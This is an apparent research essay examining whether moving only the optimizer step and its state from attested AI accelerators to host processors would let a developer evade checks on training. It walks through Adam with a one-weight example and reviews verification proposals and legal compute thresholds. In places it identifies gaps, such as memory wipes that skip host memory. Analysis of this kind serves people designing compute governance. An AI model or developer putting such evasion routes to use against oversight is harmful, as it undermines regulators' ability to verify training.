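# Moving only optimizer state and weight updates outside attested AI accelerators

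## Training steps, optimizer state and attested accelerators

Optimizer offloading is a technique for training neural networks in which a computer's ordinary processor, rather than its AI chip, computes the network's new weights. The weights are the numbers that determine the network's output for each input, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. Nearly all of training's arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, most of them data-center GPUs. The optimizer step, the last part of each training round, needs little enough computation that it can run elsewhere.

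Some researchers want governments to be able to set rules on the training of the most powerful models and to check compliance through the accelerators. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one such design, in which chips log traces of their activity for inspectors to examine later. Some accelerators can already sign statements about their identity and firmware, a process called attestation. But if part of training moves to a processor that nobody checks, the accelerator may no longer reveal that training is taking place.

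### One training step, with numbers

The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight, w. If w is 0.5 and a training example has the input 2 and the correct answer 3, the forward pass runs the input through the network and gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. That is off by 2, and squaring the error gives a "loss" of 4. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Here the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. It is negative, so a slightly larger w would make the loss smaller.

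The optimizer step turns the gradient into a new weight. The crudest method subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from w and forgets about it. Adam, the method that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, has a memory. For each weight it keeps m, a running average of recent gradients, and v, a running average of their squares. With the default settings, the arithmetic at step t for a gradient g is:

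- m becomes 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g
- v becomes 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²
- w becomes w − 0.001 × m̂ / (√v̂ + 0.00000001)

Here m̂ is m divided by (1 − 0.9ᵗ) and v̂ is v divided by (1 − 0.999ᵗ). Both averages start at zero, which biases them towards zero in the early steps, and the division corrects this bias. The tiny number in the last line only prevents division by zero.

With g = −8 at the first step, m is −0.8 and v is 0.064. The corrections turn these into −8 and 64, the ratio −8/√64 is −1, and w rises by 0.001 to 0.501. The second example has input 2 and correct answer 0. The network outputs 1.002, and the gradient is about +4, which on its own would lower the weight.

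| | Start | After step 1 (gradient −8) | After step 2 (gradient +4.008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | −0.8 | −0.3192 |
| v | 0 | 0.064 | 0.0800 |
| w | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.50127 |

The weight went up anyway, because m still carried the first, larger gradient, which outweighed the second. If m and v had been lost between the two steps, Adam would have treated the second gradient as its first and moved the weight down to 0.500. Continuing a training run, or replaying part of it, therefore requires m and v, together called the optimizer state, as well as the weights. Shavit makes the same point about the saved checkpoints from which an inspector would replay training.

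The optimizer step used g, m, v and w, but not the input or the correct answer. It can therefore run on a different chip from the one that read the data, as long as the gradient gets there and the new weight gets back before the next forward pass. Its work grows only with the number of weights, while the work of the forward and backward passes also grows with the number of examples. Real models have billions of weights and average the gradient over many examples at a time, but each weight goes through the same few operations as w did here. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts Adam among the most commonly used optimizers of its family.

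Inference, the use of a finished model, consists only of forward passes, in which the network computes an output from an input. There is no correct answer to compare the output with, so there is no loss, gradient, m or v, and w does not change. A chatbot runs one forward pass on the prompt and another for each piece of text it adds to its reply. The accelerator's memory does change, because it stores intermediate results from the conversation so far.

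### The machine, and why its memory runs short

The accelerators in an AI server do the heavy arithmetic and keep the data they are working on in their own memory, which is very fast but fairly small. The host is the server's ordinary processor (CPU) and its main memory, which is larger and slower. It starts programs, feeds in data and sends the accelerators their instructions. A link, usually PCIe, connects the host to the accelerators. Accelerators in one server often have a separate, faster network among themselves, which NVIDIA calls NVLink.

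Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021) ran the experiments in *ZeRO-Offload* on a server with sixteen NVIDIA V100 accelerators with 32 GB of memory each, two Intel Xeon processors with 1.5 TB of main memory, and a PCIe link rated at 32 GB per second. They put main memory at ten or more times the speed of the link, and accelerator memory at ten times the speed of main memory. Accelerators now have more memory, but the basic layout is the same. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a server with two Xeon processors and eight B200 accelerators, each with 183 GB of usable memory.

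A model needs far more memory to train than to run, because training also stores gradients and optimizer state. For years this limited the size of the models that people with little hardware could train. On one 32 GB accelerator, Ren and colleagues could train a model of at most 1.4 billion weights with the standard PyTorch software. With ZeRO-Offload, which moves the optimizer step and its state to the host, they could train 13 billion weights on the same accelerator. By their account, the alternative for a model of 10 billion weights was a server with sixteen accelerators that cost more than $100,000. ZeRO-Offload is part of DeepSpeed, an open-source library, and users can turn it on by changing a few lines of code.

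Updating weights on ordinary processors is an older idea. *Dive into Big Model Training* (Liu and Jiang, 2022) describes the "parameter server" design, in which GPUs run the forward and backward passes and send gradients to CPUs, which update the weights and send them back. According to the paper, the main alternative, which keeps everything on GPU machines, is faster for most distributed training jobs.

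Running an optimizer on the host is a common practice, and a verifier who finds it may be seeing the result of a memory shortage. A student training a model on one graphics card might do the same. It should look odder in a very large run on a cluster with memory to spare, though it could still be an engineering choice. Because the practice is common, an evader would need no special software and would have a ready excuse.

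### What attestation proves

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and firmware to a remote verifier. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, much of which NVIDIA has not documented publicly. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key, unique to the chip, into the silicon. When the chip starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. The verifier checks a chain of certificates from the chip up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. The verifier then requests the report, which holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. If the hashes match the values NVIDIA publishes for that version,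 the chip is genuine and runs the firmware it should.

Nothing on that list describes the workload. A valid report from an H100 identifies the chip, its firmware and its driver, but the chip could then train a model or serve one. To confirm that the chip is not training, a verifier needs something more, such as attested firmware that records what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines one version, a separate "guarantee processor" that issues signed receipts for workloads. A developer could show that no forbidden run took place with receipts that together account for the full capacity of its data centers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such designs as still needing research and development.

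Attestation is also part of a product line, confidential computing, that was designed for a different purpose: letting a customer run software on someone else's machine without the machine's owner reading the data. A verifier of training rules has the opposite problem, because the party who controls the software may be the one suspected of breaking them. Confidential mode can also make the chip harder to monitor. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's control registers from the host with the mode on, only 1,042 of about 4.2 million readings were non-zero. Nearly all the others were zero because a firewall hides the registers.

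### Why the accelerator and not the host

Hosts can attest too. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the procedures for processors and accelerators side by side, and they follow much the same pattern of signed measurements and certificates. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU. In the setup that Asad and Grunseid describe, the remote party checks the GPU's report together with a signed statement from the Intel processor covering the software loaded at launch.

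Proposals for governing AI nonetheless concentrate on the accelerator. Ansari calls NVIDIA's system the most relevant one at present because the protected environment is on the AI chip itself, and considers AMD's processor-based equivalent less relevant because its attestation is mainly on the CPU side. Shavit gives several reasons for focusing on accelerators. The largest training runs effectively need them in large numbers because training without them is much less efficient, and data-center operators buy most of these chips, so a registry of owners is feasible. The weights are also in the accelerator's memory during training, where firmware can take a snapshot of them. Host processors are in servers of every kind, so tracking them all would be a much larger and more intrusive task. If an accelerator lacks the hardware for attestation, however, Shavit suggests that its owner might have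 to tie it permanently to a host CPU that has it.

In April 2026, Ansari reported that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support workloads spread over several GPUs, which would rule out any serious training. That objection had weakened by June, after Asad and Grunseid measured training on eight B200s in confidential mode and found it 10 to 13% slower. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and they assumed the system was secure without testing it. Their tests also used only one server, while frontier runs use a great many. They found that with encryption on, data moved between host and accelerator at only about 10 GB per second, and adding host threads did not help. This matters for offloading because an offloaded optimizer sends its gradients and new weights over this path.

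Physical access is a further weakness. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited time and access to a chip can defeat its attestation, and so adds physical inspections of a random sample of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat on-chip features as only one of six layers of verification. The others are taps on the network between chips, sensors for things like power draw, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done on them.

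### The argument in four premises

The claim to examine is that a developer can defeat checks on attested accelerators, at little cost, by moving only the optimizer state and the weight update to the host. It supposes a verifier whose attested evidence stops at the accelerator. If the verifier also demands attestation from the host, and knows what the software on it does, the optimizer has only moved from one inspected place to another. Granting the narrower verifier, the argument runs:

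1. Some test treats the optimizer step as the mark of training, the feature that tells training from inference.
2. The optimizer step is small enough to run on the host.
3. Moving it there costs little throughput, meaning that training goes on at close to its former speed.
4. What stays on the accelerator does not look like training.

The conclusion holds only if all four conditions do. If no test looks for the optimizer step, removing it takes away nothing the verifier was relying on. If the host can't keep up with the arithmetic, the plan fails. Even a step that needs little arithmetic can be slow to move, because gradients for every weight must cross a slow link in one direction and new weights must come back in the other. A developer who loses much speed this way needs more chips or more time to train the same model, which makes the run larger and easier to notice. And if the backward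 passes left on the accelerator are enough to reveal training, the verifier has lost only one of several signs of it.

Each premise needs its own test, in the order above, with a different kind of evidence. Verification proposals and legal texts are the evidence for what marks training. The size of the optimizer step can be found by counting operations and bytes, and the slowdown can be found from published measurements. The last premise depends on what can be learned from an accelerator's memory, power draw and data traffic once the optimizer has been removed.

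## What verification proposals treat as the mark of training

Premise 1 holds only if some test checks for the optimizer step. Seven works propose ways to verify how developers use AI chips, but none of their checks is designed to detect that step. The closest is a suggestion in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a monitor could watch for weights changing in memory. They list this among nine speculative differences between training and inference, and say it is unclear how anyone would implement it or how reliable it would be.

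Most of the other checks work without recognising training. The verifier either checks the developer's declaration of what the chips did or takes away something that a large training run needs.

### Checking declared work

In Shavit's design, the accelerator's firmware freezes the chip at random moments and copies the weights from its memory to the host, which stores them. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy and either stores the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. Because the timing is random, the owner cannot swap in other weights just before a copy. In the worked example, the firmware copies each chip's weights about once every ten days.

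For every hash that an inspector later finds, the owner must produce a training transcript containing the data in order, the settings, the random seed and a series of saved checkpoints. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, re-runs the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The match only has to be approximate, because hardware noise makes identical runs diverge. The method is not yet reliable, because researchers have found ways to fake the transcripts used in earlier versions.

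The optimizer step matters because the verifier has to replay it, which with Adam requires the moment estimates m and v as well as the weights. It doesn't matter where the original run kept m and v, since the owner has to hand them over either way. The snapshots also still work, because the accelerator needs the current weights for its next forward pass whether it or the host computed them.

Shavit does not claim that the snapshots identify training. Accelerators also run jobs such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell these from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging for now. The owner of a chip that does log must account for any weights found in its snapshots. If the chip was only serving a model, the weights should match that model.

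Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes checking a developer's declared work against recorded network traffic. Network taps copy the data passing through the cables in and out of the servers. The developer keeps the recordings and gives the verifier only signed hashes of them. The verifier then picks some records at random, and the developer must enter them into a sealed environment that re-runs the work and reports whether it matches. The records are meant to identify every forward pass, with the hardware and time at which it ran. Covert training would show up as traffic that no declared work explains. Cankaya thinks coarser evidence, such as the share of computing spent on training, would not be enough against a determined state. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya invites corrections.

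*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a narrower version that checks only the outputs. The developer names the model it is serving, and verifiers sample pairs of inputs and outputs from each server and confirm that the named model produces those outputs. If this worked perfectly, nothing hidden on the server could influence the outputs. But inference is not perfectly repeatable, and according to the essay, current prototypes leave about 1% of the traffic unexplained. It puts the safe level at 0.01%, which no prototype known to its author had reached. A later note in the essay gives a more optimistic view of how quickly the method could be developed.

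The technical layers that Baker and colleagues propose also rely on declared work. Chips would log traces of their activity, and taps would let a verifier look for discrepancies with what the developer declared. Power meters would let the verifier estimate a data center's total computing and compare it with the sum of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart call this last idea compute accounting. If verified work fills nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

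Offloading the optimizer does little to evade compute accounting. It removes only a small share of the accelerators' work, and the developer still has to explain the hours they spend on forward and backward passes. A more serious difficulty for compute accounting is that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. This large gap exists whether or not the developer offloads the optimizer.

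### Limits on traffic between servers

A large training run keeps many copies of the model, each spread over a group of accelerators often called a pod. The copies process different examples and then average their gradients, so that they all make the same change to the weights. In the standard method this happens at every step, and the data each pod sends is about as large as the model. Copies that only serve users receive and return text, and don't need to communicate with each other.

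Scher and Thiergart compared the bandwidth needed to train and to serve Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, trained with 128 accelerators per copy. At two bytes per gradient, each pod has to send and receive about 812 GB every 6.2 seconds during training, or 131 GB per second in each direction. The same pod serving text needs at most about 85 KB per second, 1.5 million times less. Because some training methods synchronise less often and compress what they send, they divided the training figure by 10,000, to 13.1 MB per second. They then suggested a limit of 125 KB per second, which would slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold. They call the numbers illustrative. Loading the model at that rate would take 75 days, so the limit would have to be lifted occasionally.

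Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared training and inference traffic between two servers with two accelerators each. Inference with a text model sent around 10 KB per second, while training sent 1 to 3 GB per second. Image generation was the most demanding kind of inference, but its bursts of about 700 KB per second stayed under their proposed limit of 1 MB per second. They also trained a model with DiLoCo, in which each server trains on its own and synchronises only occasionally, here every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronisation produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second, which their alarm detected.

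The experiment was small, and the monitor was software running on the developer's own machines, which they say makes it trivial to fool. They also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, consists largely of inference. Such a run might need much less traffic between servers than the pretraining they had in mind.

A limit on network traffic between servers works about as well against offloaded training as against ordinary training, though it fails against both if the run fits inside one pod. The gradients from all copies of the model must still be combined before the weights change, whether a host or an accelerator computes the update. Scher and Thiergart assume that the developer has a central server, exempt from the limits, that holds the master copy of the model. Each pod must still send its results there and get new weights back. Offloading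 adds traffic between an accelerator and its own host, usually inside one server, and the limit doesn't cover that traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor did count bytes on the PCIe link, but their limit applied to the network.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the direction of traffic. When a model is too large for one chip, some chips can hold its early layers and others its later layers. Inference passes data forwards through these chips, while the backward pass in training sends gradients the other way. A network that carried data only forwards would block the gradients, but it would probably need custom equipment, and Scher and Thiergart don't know how easily a developer could get around it.

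One traffic proposal, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, does account for host memory. It caps each pod's outside traffic at 1 gigabit per second and sends every request to a randomly chosen pod, so that pods can't easily pass work to one another. The aim is to prevent the training of a model with 60 trillion weights, which the company takes to be about ten times larger than the current frontier. At 8 bytes per weight, the weights and optimizer state would need 480 TB. A pod of 72 accelerators has 13.5 TB of accelerator memory, so the run would need 36 pods. If the developer also uses the host's memory, a pod has 30.5 TB and 16 pods are enough.

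Using fewer pods reduces traffic over the slow connections. Lucid Computing estimates that, before any compression of the traffic, training with the best-known low-communication methods would be about 7,800 times slower than normal without host memory and 1,500 times slower with it. Offloading would therefore make training about five times faster, but still too slow to be practical. These figures come from an appendix that the company had an AI model generate, and nobody has yet built or attacked the system. They don't apply to models small enough to train inside one pod, which the company leaves to other methods.

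### Why a memory wipe has to reach the host

Verifiers could also erase a server's memory at intervals, so that a hidden training run would lose its progress. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* outlines a way to check the erasure. The verifier sets a seed, a starting number from which every chip generates the same random-looking data, and the chips fill their memory with that data. The verifier then asks randomly chosen chips for parts of it. Generating the data takes time, so a chip that answers quickly must be storing it, which means the chip's previous contents are gone. The developer then reloads the approved model through a fast channel that accepts nothing else.

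A rack of 100 accelerators with 192 GB each has 19.2 TB of memory, and a small hidden model of 1 GB would take up only 0.005% of it. The essay therefore requires the verifier to account for more than 99.99% of the memory, and it rates the method as possibly impractical.

Wiping only the accelerators would barely disrupt an offloaded run, because the host keeps m, v and the copy of the weights that the optimizer updates. In the one-weight example, if the wipe comes after the first step, the host still has m = −0.8, v = 0.064 and w = 0.501. It sends the weight to the accelerator again, and the second step ends at w = 0.50127, the same as without the wipe. The developer loses at most the step in progress. If everything were on the accelerator, the same wipe would destroy the run's only copy of its state, unless the developer had saved a checkpoint elsewhere.

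A useful wipe therefore has to cover host memory too. The server that Ren and colleagues used for ZeRO-Offload had 512 GB of memory across its sixteen accelerators and 1.5 TB on the host, so wiping only the accelerators would have cleared a quarter of the total. In Lucid Computing's pod, it would clear less than half.

Host memory is also harder to clear, because the operating system and the software that serves the model are using it. A verifier that may leave 0.01% unchecked could skip about 150 MB on a 1.5 TB host, which is probably less than the operating system alone uses. The verifier would need another way to inspect the rest of the memory in use. Disks raise the same problem, and Lucid Computing recommends that developers declare each pod's local storage and that verifiers cap and inspect it.

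The essay's related proposal, proof of memory, also needs to cover host memory. The verifier calculates how much memory the declared inference should use and checks that this accounts for nearly all of the servers' memory. If the calculation leaves out host memory, the check does not cover an optimizer state offloaded there.

### Lists of permitted operations, and the count

A more direct approach is to control which programs an accelerator may run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an international authority could certify code for tasks as narrow as running one particular model on one type of server, and that chips would run only certified code. Neither the optimizer nor the backward pass would be certified, so a developer couldn't get around the restriction by moving the optimizer to the host.

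Scher and Thiergart also consider the reverse, a list of forbidden operations, with backpropagation (the calculation in the backward pass) as the example. They rate its feasibility as low, estimate that development would take 2 to 15 years, and say it may be impossible because the mathematics closely resembles that of other operations. If a regulator's list contained only the optimizer's operations, offloading them would defeat it completely. Premise 1 would be true of that list, but Scher and Thiergart don't propose it.

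Their other speculative differences include power draw, chip utilization, the number of chips in use and numerical precision. They think a developer could fake many of these with a modest penalty, such as 20% slower training. The readings would be more useful if an inspector reviewed the code once while measuring the chips, then checked only that later measurements stayed close to that baseline. Classifiers built on such telemetry are discussed later because they look for signs of the whole workload.

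| Proposal | What the verifier observes | Where | Does the optimizer step enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit: weight snapshots | Weights at random moments, matched to a training transcript | Accelerator memory, then a trusted cluster | Yes, in the replay; its state belongs in the checkpoints |
| Baker and colleagues: technical layers | Activity logs, traffic and power, compared with declared work | Accelerator, cables, power supply | Only as part of declared work |
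| Cankaya: taps with replay | Recorded traffic, re-run in samples | Cables between servers | No |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*: output checks | Whether the declared model gives the sampled outputs | Traffic in and out of each server | No |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*: memory wipes | Whether memory holds the required random data | Server memory | No, but the wipe must reach its state |
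| Sarbakysh and Moskvin: traffic limits | Bytes sent between servers | Network | No |
| Lucid Computing: traffic limits and random routing | Traffic and memory of each pod | Pod's outside connection, hardware inspection | Only as state that takes up memory |
| Scher and Thiergart: permitted operations | Which code the chip runs | Accelerator software | Not by name; certified inference code would exclude it |
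| Scher and Thiergart: changing weights | Values in memory over time | Accelerator memory | Yes, through its result |

None of the seven works uses the optimizer step as its mark of training in the checks described here, though one raises the weight update as a possibility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, two of which overlap with the works above, and sorts their measures for keeping monitored chips within the rules into fifteen categories. On-site inspectors appear in seven of the eight proposals, limits on bandwidth or latency in five, and re-running declared work in three. No category is specific to optimizer steps or weight updates, though the categories are broad and could include such a check. Premise 1 is therefore weaker than it sounds, because offloading would remove a sign of training that hardly anyone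 proposes to look for.

The host still matters. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors out of their comparison and say that further research should establish whether such chips could produce violations. The memory wipe is not defined in terms of the optimizer, but it can still fail if it covers only the accelerator.

### Four candidate marks

Future tests might still use the optimizer step as the mark of training. The alternatives are the backward pass, changed weights and the exchange of gradients between chips. An ideal mark would appear in all training and in nothing else, and a verifier could see it on the accelerator.

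The **backward pass** takes a large part of the computing, so a developer can't easily move it off the accelerator. But researchers also run it on finished models, for instance to find which parts of an input most affected the output. In the one-weight network, the loss changes with the input at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −2. Computing this rate takes a backward pass but leaves the weight at 0.5. In a network with many layers, the calculation goes back through every layer to the input, much as it does in training. A ban on backward passes would stop this research along with training.

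The opposite failure is also possible, since some training needs no backward pass. Suppose we try weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the first example. The outputs are 1.2 and 0.8, and the losses are 3.24 and 4.84. The higher weight has the lower loss, so the weight should go up. Dividing the difference in losses by the difference in weights gives −1.6 / 0.2 = −8, the same gradient the backward pass gave, using only two forward passes. With billions of weights, a pair of trials gives only a very rough idea of which way each weight should move, so most training uses the backward pass. Still, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* mentions in passing that evolution-style methods based on inference might not need gradients.

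In principle, the **optimizer step** is a better mark, since neither studying a model with gradients nor loading one requires it. It can still mislead, because researchers can run Adam on an input without changing the weights, for example to find the image that a network responds to most strongly. Training by trial and error may or may not use it. The main problem is that a verifier can see the optimizer step on the accelerator only if the developer chooses to run it there, and people who are short of accelerator memory already run it elsewhere for ordinary reasons. Of the four marks, this is the easiest to move off the accelerator.

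Training by definition changes the weights, and the accelerator must hold the latest weights to run its next forward pass, so the changes remain visible there after offloading, at least in principle. To detect them, a monitor would have to find the weights in memory, where different programs put them in different places, and compare them over time. It would also have to distinguish training from a server loading a new model, which changes every weight too.

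The traffic limits target gradient exchange between chips. Very large training runs can't avoid it, but a model that trains on one chip has none. Gradient exchange also happens outside training, when researchers study a large model spread over several chips. A verifier can best observe it on the cables, where there is no need to trust the accelerator's own readings.

| Case | Is it training? | Backward pass | Optimizer step | Changed weights | Gradient exchange between chips |
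|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients for studying a model | No | Yes | No | No | Only if the model spans several chips |
| Small adapter on frozen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the adapter | Adapter only | Small, or none on one chip |
| Training without a backward pass | Yes | No | Depends on the method | Yes | No, but chips may exchange scores or weights |
| Loading a new model | No | No | No | Yes | No |

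An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model frozen; LoRA is the best-known method. A monitor that compared only the main weights would miss this training, because those weights don't change. Adapter training also produces less traffic than training the full model. If an adapter has 1% as many weights as the model, its gradients are 1% as large, which narrows the gap between training and inference traffic by a factor of 100. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether traffic limits would stop adapter training. Changes in an adapter don't prove that training occurred, because a server may switch between ready-made adapters for different customers.

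Whether a verifier should check for adapters depends on the rule being enforced. A ban on training new frontier models may not need to cover them. But Shavit acknowledges that people can do serious harm by further training an existing model. Shavit's design excludes such small-scale training because enforcing rules on it through hardware would mean policing what citizens do on their personal computers, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable.

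Model loading is the hardest case to distinguish from offloaded training, because in both cases the accelerator receives new weights from outside. In ordinary training, the accelerator computes its own new weights. After offloading, the host computes them and sends them to the accelerator, so each step ends with something like a small model load. A monitor that saw only the arriving weights could mistake offloaded training for model loading, or the reverse.

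Two signs distinguish loading a model from running an offloaded training step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a load moves data in one direction, whereas an offloaded step also sends gradients out to the host, roughly one value per weight. A server that loads a model then uses it unchanged, usually for a long time, while an offloaded run repeatedly brings in new weights, each set only slightly different from the last. To detect either sign, the verifier has to monitor the link between the accelerator and the host, which the limits on traffic between servers don't cover.

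## How laws and treaty drafts define and count training

The main official texts and the most detailed draft treaty define training by counting operations, by changes to the weights or by the purpose of the work. None of their definitions depends on which processor does the work, so moving the optimizer step from the AI chip to the host would not by itself take a developer outside them. Premise 1 could hold in law if a statute instead defined training as running an optimizer on an AI chip.

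Legal definitions of training determine whether a developer trained a model, but not whether anyone could show it from the chips' records. Training takes place whether the accelerator or the host does Adam's arithmetic, because the weights change in the same way. But an inspector who sees only the accelerator has less evidence of training if the host computed the update.

### The EU threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as models "with systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

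Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Adam's multiplications, divisions and square roots fit that description on any processor. Under Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, the training total covers pre-training, fine-tuning, the production of synthetic data and any other work meant to make the model more capable before its release. The optimizer step has that purpose, because ordinary training would not change the weights without it.

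Getting under the threshold would not by itself exempt a provider from the extra duties. A model also belongs in the class if technical evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative.

### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a provider should count its training compute. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For models without systemic risk, they define training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" (parameters are the model's weights). For models with systemic risk, a provider should include at least that compute. This wording covers the optimizer step, which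 produces the update, and makes no exception for a step that runs on the host.

The wider rule for large models counts all compute that contributed to their capabilities, even if it involved no weight updates. Suppose a developer generates 100 samples of text and picks the best ten for training. Unless the data is public, the compute for all 100 samples counts. Generating them takes only forward passes, so a perfect on-chip test would correctly classify the work as inference, even though it adds to the legal total.

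Accelerators also do computation that the legal total can leave out. Providers need not count the compute for training an auxiliary model, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers, although on an accelerator this looks like any other training. They can also leave out evaluations, operations that the chips repeat to save memory, and failed experiments that only informed the researchers. The guidelines would therefore support the lower, declared figure in Scher and Thiergart's example. Chip records and the legal total can differ a great deal even when nothing is offloaded.

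The guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model's design and multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each, where a full pass is a forward pass and a backward pass. For many large language models this comes to roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model trains on. For a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the result is about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula doesn't count the optimizer step, even when the accelerator performs it, so moving that step to the host doesn't change the estimate.

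The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training an image model took 200,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 TFLOPS. At 50% utilization, the total is about 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP.

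If this model's provider had offloaded the optimizer, and waiting for the host had made the job take 10% longer, the run would have used 220,000 GPU-hours. Remeasuring utilization would give about 45% and leave the total unchanged, but keeping the old 50% would raise the estimate to 1.19 × 10²³. Offloading could therefore bring a provider that doesn't remeasure utilization closer to a threshold. The phrase "other hardware units" could also cover the host's processors, adding to the total.

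The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. The optimizer accounts for far less than 30% of the operations, as the next section shows, so leaving it out would matter only for a model almost exactly at the threshold.

A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which does not represent the Commission's position, comes closer to naming the optimizer step. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) includes "optimisation steps that directly modify the model's weights" in its suggested definition of training. It would let providers omit element-wise operations, which apply the same arithmetic to each number separately, because they add so little to the total. The Adam optimizer's arithmetic is element-wise, so providers could leave it out of the count even though the definition includes it.

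Their method also covers adapter training. For each token, they count six operations for every weight that training changes and four for every frozen weight. If the adapter has 1% as many weights as the frozen model, training it takes about 4.06 operations per frozen weight per token. That is about two-thirds of what training the whole model on the same text would take, even though the original weights don't change.

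### American laws and a rescinded order

California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Because integer operations count, a developer cannot keep operations out of the total by using whole-number arithmetic. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Moving the optimizer step to the host would not remove its operations from either total, because neither definition depends on which processor performs them.

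Both laws follow the approach of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. According to Ansari, a separate duty applied to computing clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The Commission's guidelines list an H100's peak speed as 989 TFLOPS, so such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s. This duty depended on the cluster's capacity, regardless of where its owner ran the optimizer.

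The order also told the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers. In January 2024 the department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who used the service to "train a large AI model" with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. This test depends on what the model could do, regardless of how the training software divides its work. A customer who rents an AI server usually gets the host as well as the accelerators, so an offloaded run would still take place on the provider's machines. A bigger problem for such a rule, raised by Ansari, is that a customer can split its work between several providers or countries.

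### A draft treaty that bans large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. Scher also wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with Thiergart.

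Article II of the draft defines a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". An offloaded run fits this definition because the process that optimizes the weights includes the host's part of the work. The definition also covers training without a backward pass, such as by comparing two trial weights.

Article IV then limits training by the number of operations. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring. The count is either the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If the conversion went by the number of bits, an optimizer step that the host runs in 32-bit arithmetic would count double. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.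 The optimizer's share of the count would be small under both rules.

Under this draft, unauthorized development that breaks the limits of Article IV "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence, so a developer could not defend a forbidden run by pointing to a harmless purpose.

Offloading might still matter legally for a run that needs approval. Under the draft, the developer must hand over all training code and data, and inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing at the facility. The code may use only techniques on an approved list, and a technical body agrees in advance on which small changes the developer can make during training. The draft counts optimizers and "parallelism strategies" among the methods used to create frontier models. A developer who moved the optimizer to the host partway through without permission could therefore break the terms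 of approval, even if the run was otherwise legal.

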